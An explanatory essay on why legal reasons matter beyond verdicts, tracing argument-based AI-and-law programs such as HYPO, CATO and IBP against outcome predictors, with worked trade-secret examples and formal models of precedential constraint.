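# Reasons or Verdicts: Argument-Based and Outcome-Based AI in Law, and What They Teach About Transparency

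## What do legal reasons do that a verdict alone does not?

For about fifty years, computer scientists and lawyers in the field of artificial intelligence and law have built programs that do parts of a lawyer's work. Since the 1980s, some have written programs that argue from past cases much as lawyers do, citing a case for one side and then looking for the other side's answer. Others train statistical models on past decisions to predict who will win. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, now produce a verdict and a fluent justification together.

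The difference between these programs matters only if legal reasons have value beyond the verdict. Courts have faced that question for much longer than programmers have, so this section starts with a court.

### One gift, two lawsuits

Suppose a trustee, who holds property for another person's benefit, wrongly gives land to a woman who doesn't know anything is wrong, and the beneficiary sues to get it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses a dispute like this to show how case law works.

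Both sides agree on what happened but disagree about the rule, meaning which facts carry which legal consequence. The beneficiary relies on three facts: the woman received trust property, the trustee broke the trust by handing it over, and she paid nothing. The woman answers that the trustee had good title and the power to transfer it, and that she acted in good faith. The court rules for the beneficiary, holding that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must give it back.

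A full judgment in such a case sets out the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. The result, "the beneficiary wins", settles who gets this plot of land but is consistent with many different rulings. The ruling might be that recipients of trust property always lose, or that only those who paid nothing do. A later judge needs to know which, and can't tell from the result.

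A precedent is an earlier decided case that a later court must follow or distinguish. Most cases never become precedents, because the parties only disagree about who did what. In common-law countries, chiefly England and places whose law descends from it, a court generally has to follow a higher court's precedent even if it thinks the higher court got the law wrong. Only some courts can overrule a precedent. Civil-law systems, which grew up in continental Europe, also give weight to high court decisions, but Santosh, Ashley and colleagues note in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) that lawyers there mostly condense these decisions into interpretive rules attached to a written code and pay less attention to the facts of the old case.

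Now a second recipient comes to court. She too received trust property in breach of trust and paid nothing, but she has since used it as security for a loan. The wording of the first ruling covers her, but the court may still let her keep the property by distinguishing the first case, which means pointing to a difference that justifies not following it. Here the difference is that she relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it.

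The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one, and it must be consistent with the old result. So the second court adds a condition. A recipient who took trust property, in breach of trust and without paying, *and who relied on the gift to her disadvantage*, may keep it. The first recipient had not relied on anything, so she would still have to give the land back.

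The binding part of a decision, which lawyers call its *ratio decidendi* or rationale, is the rule or conditions on which the decision rests and that can justify it. Finding it takes some work. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That decision could be read as a precedent about beverages, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The reasoning in the judgment usually supports one level of generality over the others, but sometimes leaves the matter open.

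### Why judges have to give reasons

Legal reasons are written for the losing party as well as for later courts, and English courts have set aside judgments because that party could not tell why it had lost.

O'Hanlon (1999), in *Friday Law Report*, summarised the leading example, *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*. A valuer inspected a flat and reported no apparent hazard from ground movement. When the buyers later tried to sell, the new purchaser's lender hired the same firm, a different surveyor found structural movement, and the sale collapsed. The buyers sued. The question at trial was whether the flat was already subsiding when it was first surveyed, and each side called an engineer and a valuer. The judge preferred the defendants' experts but gave no reason.

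The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial even though, as *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000) records, everyone accepted that the evidence allowed the judge's conclusion. The judgment ran to 29 pages, according to passages from the English authorities collected in Hill's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* (2026), but it left out the one step in the reasoning that decided the case.

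Lord Justice Henry gave two grounds for the duty. Fairness requires that the losing party know why they lost, since otherwise they cannot tell whether the judge made a mistake worth appealing. Having to give reasons also "concentrates the mind", so the judge is more likely to reach a decision that the evidence supports. Three years later, in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*, the same court added that reasons help make decisions acceptable to the public and set precedents. It also quoted an Australian judge who thought precedent-setting peripheral, because a judgment is written first for the parties.

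A judge's duty to give reasons is limited. A judge need not answer every argument. If a case depends only on which of two witnesses is telling the truth, "I believe this one" may be enough, and many procedural rulings need no reasons at all. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) points out that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or none at all. But when experts have argued both sides of a point, the judge must engage with their arguments and explain the choice between them.

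Canadian law takes a similar position. In *R. v. Sheppard* (2002), the trial judge convicted a man in a case about stolen windows that were never found in his possession. The judge explained the conviction in a single sentence, which mentioned the testimony, the burden of proof and the credibility of witnesses but addressed none of the difficulties in the case. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order for a new trial because an appeal court could not review whether a decision explained that way was correct. The 29-page judgment in England failed for nearly the same reason, because nobody could check the decisive step.

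Judges have long said that writing reasons makes them think harder. They speak of an opinion that "won't write", meaning that they can't justify the result they had planned when they try to write out the argument. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested the idea on 145 serving judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car, hit their motorcycle and fatally injured one of them. The question was whether this was legitimate self-defence, or excessive force and so manslaughter. Some of the judges also read that the woman was a government official, that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that same day, and that she would be tried separately for it.

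The bribe had no bearing on self-defence, but judges who decided straight away were significantly harsher when they knew about it. Among judges who had to write their reasons before deciding, the gap was smaller, and they reported less confidence in their decisions. Making judges wait one minute before deciding had a similar effect, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from stopping to think, and that writing reasons is one way to make judges do so. The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), also found that judges who delegated the reason-writing, as many do to their clerks, ended up more biased.

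The size of the effect is uncertain because these were short online exercises and the 145 judges were split into six groups of about 24. But a related set of experiments with 184 judges points the same way. In one experiment, the case involved a poor man who had injured a stranger while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle, and who owed more than he could easily pay. Judges who wrote their reasons before the verdict were more inclined to apply the law as it stood than judges who wrote them afterwards. In another experiment, telling judges that law students would discuss their decisions made no detectable difference, though Liu acknowledges that this prompt may have been too weak.

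### Two meanings of "explain"

Explaining a decision can mean saying what caused it or what justifies it. People and courts often switch between the two meanings.

In the earlier case of the woman with the bribe money, a judge might be so disgusted by the bribe that he convicts her of manslaughter. His disgust would have caused the verdict, but it would not justify it, because the bribe belongs to a different trial.

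The judge then writes that the robbers were already fleeing, so driving after them went beyond defence. This argument may be respectable, and it might well justify the conviction, but it played no part in producing it. Liu built the scenario from real Chinese cases, in which judges came out on different sides. A colleague who has never heard of the bribe could reach the same verdict *because* of that argument and write the same paragraph. A reader who has only the paragraph cannot tell the disgusted judge from the colleague. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which judges' written reasons left out what had moved their decisions.

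The duty to give reasons mostly requires judges to justify a decision rather than explain how they reached it. In *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a trial judge's reasons tell the parties why the case came out as it did, make the judge answerable to the public, and give an appeal court something to review. TheCourt.ca's *When are a Trial Judge's Reasons Sufficient?* quotes the court's further point that reasons must show *why* the judge made the decision, through a logical connection between the verdict and its basis, but need not show *how* the judge arrived at it. The English formula separates justification from explanation less clearly. When a tribunal's reasons are unclear, an appeal court looks at the underlying material both to understand the tribunal's reasoning and to find reasons that "cogently justify" the result.

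Any decision, whether made by a judge or a program, therefore raises three separate questions: is the decision right, are the stated reasons sound, and is the explanation faithful? Reasons are sound if their facts and sources are correct and they support the conclusion under the law. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. The disgusted judge's paragraph about fleeing robbers may be sound, but it is not faithful. If he had written "I convicted her because of the bribe", his explanation would have been faithful but unsound. In either case, manslaughter could still be the right or the wrong verdict.

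### What the two kinds of program take in and give out

An argument-based system is a program that constructs legal arguments for and against a result. It works from cases or rules that somebody, usually a legal expert working with a programmer, has already put into a form the program can compare. For the land dispute, its input would be a list such as "received trust property, in breach of trust, paid nothing, relied on the gift", along with earlier cases described in the same terms. Its output would be an exchange in which the beneficiary cites the first lawsuit and the recipient distinguishes it because the earlier recipient had not relied on the gift. HYPO and CATO, two American programs from the 1980s and 1990s, are the best-known examples. Some argument-based systems also pick a winner, but many only produce the arguments.

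An outcome predictor is a model trained on decided cases to output the likely result, with or without an explanation. Its input is usually the text of a case or a table of the case's features, and its output might be a 70 per cent chance that the recipient keeps the land. If reliance, or a word that tends to appear alongside it, was associated with winning in past cases, the model can learn that pattern without anyone programming in a rule that reliance matters.

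Claims about such models often use three terms from machine learning. The training set is the decided cases from which the model learns patterns. The test set is a separate group of cases that the developers hold back during training and then use to check the model. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the model's output matches the court's decision, even if that decision was mistaken. For example, a 2016 predictor of European Court of Human Rights decisions had a reported accuracy of 79 per cent.

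Many people in the field regard the argument as the main product of legal reasoning. Rissland, Ashley and Loui wrote in *AI and Law* that "no matter how a reasoner arrives at a legal answer", someone must explain it, justify it and compare it with the alternatives. Bench-Capon goes further in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* and treats the decision itself as secondary. The builders of outcome predictors can reply that clients pay lawyers to tell them whether they will win.

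### Prophecy, decoration or public reasoning

In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes said that the object of legal study is prediction. People hire lawyers because courts can take their money or lock them up, and they want to know when that will happen. A lawyer doesn't mention that a client wore a white hat when making a contract because the hat won't change what the court does. Holmes asked his listeners to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone indifferent to morality who still wants to stay out of jail. Such a man cares about what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do, not about axioms. By "the law" Holmes meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this account, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it.

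*The Descending Trail* (1997) calls this the prediction theory of law and treats it as one of four connected ideas in Holmes's thought. Holmes also said in the lecture, about judges' written opinions, that "you can give any conclusion a logical form", and that behind the form lies a judgment, often an unconscious one, about which social interests matter more. He still wanted judges to state their real grounds, and thought law more rational when every rule refers openly to the end it serves. But he expected the future to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

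The legal realists, a largely American movement of the early twentieth century, were much more suspicious of judicial opinions. They thought that judges often reach a result on other grounds, such as policy, sympathy or temperament, and then find law to support it. A common saying, attributed to the realist judge Jerome Frank, is that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast. Schauer (2008) describes how this attitude survives among sophisticated lawyers, who see citing authorities as little more than decoration for reasons that people accept or reject on other grounds. This is a claim about what causes decisions, so someone can hold it and still agree that the opinion is a perfectly good justification.

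On an older view, reasons are part of the law itself. Sherwin cites the legal philosopher Gerald Postema's account of classical common lawyers, who thought that judges found the common law in reasonable usage "confirmed in a public process of reasoning" rather than making it. Bench-Capon holds a related modern view. He argues that when a judge makes a new rule, there is no independent fact for it to match, and that the rule succeeds if it survives appeal and other lawyers come to endorse it, so it needs a justification that can persuade them. Thorne McCarty, who built one of the first AI and law programs in the 1970s, similarly said that a lawyer or judge in a hard case constructs a theory of the disputed rules that yields the result they want, and then has to persuade their audience that it is better than the other side's.

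## How does a program build a legal argument from past cases?

Kevin Ashley, a former Wall Street lawyer, built HYPO in the 1980s for his computer science doctorate under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. In *Case-based reasoning and law*, Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) call it the first legal program to reason from actual precedents.

It dealt with one small area, American trade secrets law. A company that sues over a stolen secret has to show that the information was valuable and that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant misappropriated the information, either by using it while knowing it was confidential or by getting it through something like bribery or deception. Defendants usually answer that the information was available from legitimate sources, or that they worked it out themselves.

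To argue such a case from precedent, a lawyer needs old cases that are similar in legally relevant ways, which the bare facts don't reliably show. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, recalls a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car because all of them were dangerous without looking it. Cases can also share facts that are legally irrelevant. Ashley (1986), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, imagines a lawyer citing a case whose only resemblance to the new one is that both plaintiffs are corporations, which amounts to arguing that corporate plaintiffs should lose.

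### HYPO's dimensions

Ashley and Rissland therefore had HYPO compare cases along "dimensions", legally relevant aspects that range from favouring one side to favouring the other. HYPO has 13 dimensions. One is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff voluntarily revealed the secret. The plaintiff's claim is strongest when that number is zero and weakens with each additional person. For each dimension, the program stores a test of whether the dimension applies to a case, the fact to look up, and the direction in which a change in that fact helps the plaintiff.

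Few of the 13 dimensions have a smooth scale like this one. The dimension for security measures has eight steps, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Most of the others are yes or no, and some can help only one side. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change companies, but if the defendant paid nobody, the dimension doesn't apply, so it doesn't help the defendant.

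Ashley described 33 decided cases in these terms, and a case typically used no more than four or five of the dimensions. Bench-Capon gives two reasons why HYPO doesn't treat each case as a point in a 13-dimensional space and fit a boundary between the wins and the losses, the way a statistician might. First, HYPO was meant to model how lawyers reason, and lawyers don't reason that way. Second, fitting such a boundary would take hundreds or even thousands of cases, far more than the 33 available.

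### The rivet machine

In the finished dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1988) runs the program on a real lawsuit, *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1979. In the 1950s USM developed a machine for making blind rivets, which are fasteners that a worker can insert from one side only. Marson hired a USM employee to build a similar machine and gave him blueprints of USM's machine.

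The dispute was mostly about whether USM had protected its secret well enough. It had made employees sign nondisclosure agreements and kept the general public out of its production areas. But it hadn't stamped the drawings "confidential" or told employees that the drawings were secret, and it had let distributors, including Marson, take escorted tours.

HYPO first checks which dimensions apply to the new dispute. In the dissertation, it finds two for USM: the plaintiff took security measures, and access to the plaintiff's information saved the defendant time or expense. It also identifies near misses, which are dimensions with only some of the required facts present.

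Next it collects every stored case that shares at least one dimension with the new one and sorts them by how "on point" they are. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension the other shares, plus at least one more. A precedent that shares three dimensions does not outrank one that shares two different ones, because ranking by number would assume that every dimension matters equally. Ashley called the resulting diagram a claims lattice. It has the new case at the top, the closest precedents just below, and separate branches for precedents that resemble the new case in different ways.

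*Space Aero v. Darling* is the closest case to USM because it shares both dimensions. Below it, one branch contains cases that share only the security measures, and another contains cases that share only the competitive advantage.

From the lattice HYPO writes three-ply arguments, a form that researchers have since asked language models to produce. One side makes a point by citing a case that it wants the court to follow. The other side responds by distinguishing that case, by citing a counterexample that is at least as on point and came out the other way, or by doing both. The first side then gets a rebuttal, in which it can distinguish the counterexample. One of the arguments HYPO printed for the rivet dispute, put into ordinary prose, goes like this:

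- **Point for USM.** USM took security measures. So did the plaintiff in *Eastern Marble v. Roman Marble*, and that plaintiff won.
- **Response for Marson.** In *Eastern Marble* the plaintiff and the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and here they had not. In *Healy v. Murphy*, which is just as on point, the defendant won.
- **Rebuttal for USM.** USM took more security measures than the plaintiff in *Healy*, and Marson saved more time or expense than the defendant there.

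The real court also relied on *Eastern Marble*, distinguished *Healy* and found for USM, remarking that the law does not require the owner of a secret to take "heroic measures" to protect it. The program's argument matched the court's well, but this was a modest test because USM was one of the stored cases, which Ashley had already read and described.

Marson's side of the argument was weak. When the user asked HYPO to argue for Marson from *Healy*, the program listed no shared facts in Marson's favour. The two cases shared only the fact that both plaintiffs had taken security measures, which helps USM.

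HYPO's reasons faithfully explain its output, unlike those of the judge disgusted by the bribe. It prints *Eastern Marble* because of the shared dimension that it names, and a reader can look up both cases and check. Whether the reasons are also sound depends on how somebody has described the cases. Bench-Capon works from the version of the USM lattice in Ashley's 1990 book, which uses more dimensions than the one in the dissertation. In the book's version, *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with USM, but Marson can distinguish it because USM had disclosed secrets to outsiders, and Marson has two cases of its own that are just as on point. In the dissertation's analysis of the same lawsuit, Marson had no counterexample to *Space Aero*.

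### Changing the facts to test an argument

The program is named after hypotheticals, the invented cases that lawyers use to test a position. American Supreme Court justices often use them. In a case about whether Sony was liable for customers who copied television programmes, the studios' lawyer argued that knowing about the copying was enough to make Sony liable. A justice asked whether Xerox would then be liable for illegal photocopies. "To be consistent, Your Honor, I'd have to say yes", the lawyer answered, and the justice called this a rather extreme position.

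HYPO creates such variations by moving a case along a dimension or by changing the facts so that a dimension that nearly applied now does. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) illustrates this with a dispute about a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, whose maker had revealed its workings to a few outsiders. The defendant cites *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff lost after telling outsiders its secrets. The plaintiff answers that *Midland-Ross* involved 100 outsiders, and cites *Data General*, where the plaintiff won despite 6,000 disclosures. The defendant replies that those 6,000 people had agreed to keep the secret, while the outsiders in this dispute had not.

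The program then generates a hypothetical in which the outsiders in the new case had also agreed. *Data General* would then be the closest precedent, and the plaintiff would have the stronger argument. This tells a lawyer to ask the client whether the outsiders did agree.

### From dimensions to factors

After Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO there to teach law students how to argue with cases, and especially how to distinguish them. They kept to trade secrets law but enlarged the collection to 148 cases and replaced dimensions with 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent in a case and always favours the same side. For example, "agreed not to disclose" favours the plaintiff, and "disclosed in negotiations" favours the defendant. CATO represents each case as a list of factors plus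 the side that won.

This makes comparing cases simple enough to follow the whole procedure by hand. In an invented dispute, N, a small firm designs a silent latch for kitchen cupboards and shows the design to a manufacturer while the two negotiate a licence. The manufacturer signs an agreement not to disclose it. The talks fail, and the manufacturer brings out the same latch. In its defence, it points out that the firm disclosed the design in the negotiations, and that any engineer could see how the latch works by taking one apart.

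Suppose there are two precedents, also invented. The codes are CATO's own numbers for its factors.

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | not yet decided | F4 agreed not to disclose | F1 disclosed in negotiations; F16 reverse-engineerable |
| P1 | plaintiff | F4 agreed not to disclose; F6 security measures | F1 disclosed in negotiations |
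| P2 | defendant | F4 agreed not to disclose | F1 disclosed in negotiations; F16 reverse-engineerable; F19 no security measures |

The latch firm is the plaintiff, and it cites P1. In both cases the defendant had agreed not to disclose the secret, and the plaintiff had revealed it in negotiations. The plaintiff in P1 won anyway, so the latch firm should win too.

The manufacturer now wants to distinguish P1. Because the plaintiff won P1, a difference between the cases helps the manufacturer only if it makes the latch firm's case weaker than the earlier plaintiff's. A defendant factor in N but not in P1 does this, because the latch firm faces an objection that the earlier plaintiff did not. So does a plaintiff factor in P1 but not in N, because the latch firm lacks a point that favoured the earlier plaintiff.

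The remaining differences work the other way. If N had an extra plaintiff factor, or if P1 had an extra defendant factor, the latch firm would have an even better case than a plaintiff who won. So the manufacturer's usable distinctions are:

(defendant factors of N that are not in P1) together with (plaintiff factors of P1 that are not in N)

The defendant factors in N are F1 and F16, and P1 shares only F1, which leaves F16. The plaintiff factors in P1 are F4 and F6, and N shares only F4, which leaves F6. The manufacturer therefore argues that its opponent's latch can be reverse-engineered, unlike the product in P1, and that the plaintiff in P1 had taken security measures. If no factors had been left over, N would have been at least as strong for the plaintiff as P1 in every respect. Formal accounts of precedential constraint start from this situation.

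The manufacturer also cites P2, which the defendant won, as a counterexample. P1 shares only F4 and F1 with N. P2 shares both of those and F16, so it is more on point.

In rebuttal, the latch firm has to distinguish P2. Because the defendant won P2, the same rule applies with the sides swapped. The firm looks for plaintiff factors that are in N but not in P2 and finds none. It then looks for defendant factors that are in P2 but not in N and finds F19. The plaintiff in P2 had taken no security measures, and nobody has established that about the latch firm.

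A hypothetical like those HYPO generates shows how much this gap in the evidence matters. Suppose the latch firm can prove that it took security measures, which adds F6 to N. N then shares F1, F4 and F6 with P1, and F1, F4 and F16 with P2. Neither set contains the other, so P2 is no longer more on point than P1. The manufacturer also loses one of its two grounds for distinguishing P1.

### Which differences matter

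CATO also lets its users argue about how much a difference between cases matters. Aleven and Ashley arranged the factors in a hierarchy, where each factor is a reason for or against a more general conclusion, called an abstract factor. The top level consists of five legal issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the plaintiff tried to keep it secret.

To play down a difference, a side looks for another factor in the new case that supports the same general conclusion. The latch firm lacks the security measures that the plaintiff in P1 had. But Bench-Capon lists both security measures and the agreement not to disclose under the issue of keeping the secret, so the firm can reply that it also made an effort, by protecting the design by contract. The reply isn't very strong, because the plaintiff in P1 had both a contract and security measures.

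If the new case contains nothing of the kind, the other side can emphasise the difference. Reverse-engineerability belongs to the issue of whether the information was valuable. A plaintiff factor under that issue, such as having a unique product, might have offset it, but N has none. The manufacturer can therefore argue that P1 involved a secret worth protecting and N does not. The latch firm can likewise emphasise the difference over F19, since nothing else in N suggests that the firm was careless. Each side therefore has one good distinction of the other's precedent.

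Ashley and Aleven (1997), in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases*, describe a safeguard in the program that blocks an interpretation if other factors in the case strongly contradict it. Some conflicts inside the hierarchy are easy to resolve. For example, if the plaintiff waived confidentiality, the waiver cancels the agreement not to disclose. Other conflicts have no general answer, such as when a defendant both deceived the plaintiff and reverse-engineered the product. Whether the defendant used improper means may then depend on details that the factors leave out.

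Of CATO's eight argument moves, playing down and emphasising distinctions were new. The others, such as citing a more on-point counterexample, largely come from HYPO. Rissland and colleagues report that, in a controlled experiment, CATO taught basic skills of arguing with cases as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. It prepared students less well than the instructor for writing a legal memo, according to AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*.

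### What factors leave out

Nearly all of HYPO's dimensions have some counterpart among CATO's factors, but the factors don't record degree. In the power pack dispute, the two sides argued entirely about the number of disclosures, which was a handful in the new case against 100 and 6,000 in the precedents. In CATO all three cases have the factor "secrets disclosed to outsiders", so the plaintiff can no longer answer that it told far fewer people. USM's rebuttal that it had taken *more* precautions than the plaintiff in *Healy* is also lost if both cases have the factor for security measures.

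The law treats these factors as matters of degree. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential American summary of case law, courts should consider "the extent of measures taken" to guard the information and "the ease or difficulty" of properly acquiring or duplicating it. Bench-Capon singles out F16, the factor that hurts the latch firm, as one that caused trouble for later systems. A product's secret might be obvious at a glance or take a team of experts years to work out, and arguably anything can be reverse-engineered with enough effort.

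In CATO, a human analyst decides from the facts which factors are present, a step called factor ascription, before the program starts. If the analyst assigns F16 to N, the latch firm can play it down or cite precedents in which the plaintiff won in spite of it. But the firm can't argue that taking a latch apart tells an engineer very little, although its lawyer would probably start with that argument in a real trial.

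Even the definition of a factor can settle a legal dispute in advance. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case, the court had to decide what a hunter must do to own a wild animal. Some authorities required physical capture, and others accepted a mortal wound. Whoever defines a factor called "caught" must choose one of these rules, and so answers the question before the court.

None of this harmed CATO as a teaching tool, because its students were learning how to use factors once they had them. It matters more to anyone using such a program on a new dispute. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023) argue in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint* that dimensions should organise the facts and help decide which factors are present, and that reasoning from precedent should then use factors alone. If they are right, factors are good enough for comparing cases, but a system still has to let people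 argue about which factors are present.

### Cases together with rules

HYPO and CATO covered law that had grown mostly out of court decisions. Rissland and her student David Skalak built CABARET to handle a statute, the one governing the American tax deduction for a home office. A program can store a statute's conditions as rules, but the rules don't define their own terms. Suppose a taxpayer meets every condition except the one requiring the room to be her principal place of business. CABARET could then search its cases for an argument that she did meet this condition after all, or that the condition wasn't necessary. Its output was a memo with supporting and contrary cases. CABARET was the first program of its kind to give rules and cases equal standing and to switch between them as the argument required. The rules also narrowed the search, because a difference between two cases matters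 only if it bears on the term in dispute.

BankXX, which Rissland built with Skalak and Timur Friedman for personal bankruptcy law, gathers material for an argument by searching a network of linked cases, legal theories, citations and typical stories about debtors. It follows the links and estimates at each step which item would add most to the argument. Once it has plenty of on-point cases for one side, another such case scores low, so the search turns to other material. Bench-Capon thinks later researchers have unduly neglected BankXX.

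Checking whether an argument matches a verdict doesn't measure the argument's quality, so the builders of these programs needed other tests. Karl Branting, whose program GREBE also combined rules with cases, had a legal expert grade its analyses alongside those of law students without knowing which were which. GREBE's analyses compared favourably with the students'.

### Who decides?

Prakken describes HYPO and CATO as primarily rhetorical systems because they generate debates without computing a winner. Ashley and Rissland chose this because they thought that reasoning from cases seldom leads to one right answer, and that users should read the program's recommendations as alternatives. Ashley and another student later added a step that picks a winner, in a program called Issue-Based Prediction.

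HYPO assesses the strength of the arguments by checking whether each side has a precedent that the opponent can't counter with a more on-point one. In the rivet machine case, it found that the plaintiff could make the stronger argument. But this assessment only compares the precedents each side can cite, and doesn't determine whether USM's precautions were reasonable.

In another of Ashley's examples, two men had created an engineering program for their employer, left, and brought out a suspiciously similar one at a new company, with identical errors in the code. On the trade secrets claim, HYPO reported that both sides could make a strong argument. The former employer could rely on the nondisclosure agreement and on the product information the men had taken. The defendants could cite a case in which an employee who was the sole developer of a product won despite such an agreement. The court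 in the real lawsuit did not decide the trade secrets claim. It ruled for the employer because the men had broken their agreement, and remarked that without one they would have been free to use what they had developed.

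## How do argument-based systems reach a verdict, and what held them back?

HYPO and CATO mostly leave the decision to their users, but a court has to decide every case before it, even one that no precedent covers. At Pittsburgh, Ashley and his student Stefanie Brüninghaus adapted CATO's method to also predict the winner. *Combining Case-Based and Model-Based Reasoning for Predicting the Outcome of Legal Cases* (Brüninghaus and Ashley, 2003) describes the resulting program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP).

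### Splitting a case into issues

IBP divides a trade secrets claim into five issues and combines them with a formula that its builders took from the *Restatement of Torts*. The plaintiff wins if

The rule requires that the information was valuable and that the plaintiff tried to keep it secret. It also requires either that the defendant used improper means, or that there was a confidential relationship and the defendant used the information.

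Nearly every CATO factor bears on one or two of these issues. For example, an agreement not to disclose counts as both an effort to keep the secret and evidence of a confidential relationship.

IBP identifies the issues that a new case's factors raise and considers them one at a time. If all the factors on an issue favour the same side, that side wins the issue. If they conflict, the program forms a hypothesis about who should win the issue and tests it against precedents with the same conflicting factors. If some of those precedents went the other way, it looks for a very strong factor in them that the new case lacks and that could explain the different result. Finally, it puts the winner of each issue into the formula.

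To do this, IBP needs a measure of each factor's strength, which CATO did not record. "Knock-out" factors describe behaviour that trade secrets law plainly condemns or encourages, and they raise the favoured side's chance of winning by at least 80 per cent over its usual rate. Weak factors raise it by less than 20 per cent. Bench-Capon explains that IBP treats an issue as not raised if only weak factors bear on it.

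In the latch dispute, N, the manufacturer had agreed not to disclose the design (F4), but the firm had revealed it in negotiations (F1) and an engineer could work it out from the product (F16). F4 is the only factor relevant to the firm's efforts to keep the secret, so the firm wins that issue. F4 and F1 conflict on whether there was a confidential relationship. Both precedents contain both factors, but the plaintiff won P1 and the defendant won P2. However, the plaintiff in P2 had taken no security measures. If that counts as a knock-out factor, IBP can explain P2 away and give the firm this issue too.

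The remaining issue is the value of the information, and its only factor is F16. The manufacturer wins this issue, and because the formula requires the plaintiff to win on value, the manufacturer wins the case. But if F16 is a weak factor, IBP ignores the issue of value and the firm can win. The verdict could therefore depend on how often defendants won the stored cases that contain F16.

### How well IBP predicted

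Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 decided trade secrets cases, most of them from CATO's collection. In *Factors, Issues and Values*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give its results alongside those of other programs, including versions of HYPO and CATO that pick a winner. Naive Bayes is a simple statistical method that treats each factor as a separate piece of evidence.

| Program | Correct, all cases | Correct, where it gave an answer | Cases without an answer |
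|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.4% | 91.9% | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0 |
| CATO | 77.8% | 88.8% | 22 |
| IBP's formula without precedents | 72.6% | 86.8% | 38 |
| HYPO | 68.3% | 93.4% | 50 |

Brüninghaus and Ashley concluded that IBP predicted better than either its formula or the cases alone, and better than standard learning algorithms. Bench-Capon reports that the best of those algorithms, which learned rules from the data, reached 88 per cent accuracy. IBP therefore beat it by fewer than ten cases.

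Naive Bayes does not model issues or precedents, yet it predicted 161 of the 186 cases correctly because it started from the same factors as IBP. Much of the work of prediction is done when a person reads a case and reduces it to a handful of legally relevant points, each marked as favouring one side.

HYPO scores worst overall but best on the cases it answered. Bench-Capon thinks the comparison is a little unfair to HYPO and CATO, because their builders did not design them to predict and unanswered cases count heavily against them. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that HYPO's overall accuracy would rise from 68.3 to 81.7 per cent if it tossed a coin whenever it had no answer. But a litigant would be worse off with a coin toss presented as legal analysis than with no answer.

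### When a precedent leaves no choice

The philosopher John Horty tried to define precisely when earlier cases require a judge to reach a particular decision, which a prediction of the outcome doesn't show. Researchers call a formal account of this kind a theory of precedential constraint.

Horty proposed two models of precedent that allow courts to distinguish earlier cases, as common-law courts do all the time. He was responding to the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who held that a precedent binds later courts through its rule, and that a court bound by a rule must simply apply it. On that view, a court could not distinguish a precedent that binds it. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* sets out both of Horty's models in terms of factors.

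In the *result model*, a precedent binds only in cases that are at least as strong for the side that won it. If the plaintiff won the precedent, it forces a decision for the plaintiff in a new case when

- the new case has every plaintiff factor of the precedent, and
- the new case has no defendant factor that the precedent lacks.

If the defendant won the precedent, the same conditions apply with the sides swapped.

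The latch dispute, N, has factor F4 for the plaintiff and F1 and F16 for the defendant. The plaintiff won P1 with F4 and F6 against F1, and the defendant won P2 with F1, F16 and F19 against F4. P1 does not force a decision for the plaintiff in N, because N lacks F6, the security measures, and has an extra defendant factor, F16. P2 comes closer to forcing a decision for the defendant, because N's only plaintiff factor, F4, was also present in P2. But N lacks F19, the absence of security measures, which also counted against the plaintiff in P2. The result model therefore allows the court to decide N either way.

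The factors that stop each precedent from binding are the ones the two sides used to distinguish it in CATO: F6 and F16 for P1, and F19 for P2. Prakken proves that this always holds in the result model, where a precedent forces a decision exactly when it has no relevant differences from the new case. He also shows that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from the new case, neither list of differences can contain the other.

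The *reason model* also takes account of what the earlier judge wrote. The judgment may say that some of the winner's factors were enough on their own, and Horty treats those factors as the rule of the case. If the plaintiff won, the precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff in any new case that has all the plaintiff factors in that rule and, as before, no defendant factor that the precedent lacks. If the defendant won, the same test applies with the sides swapped.

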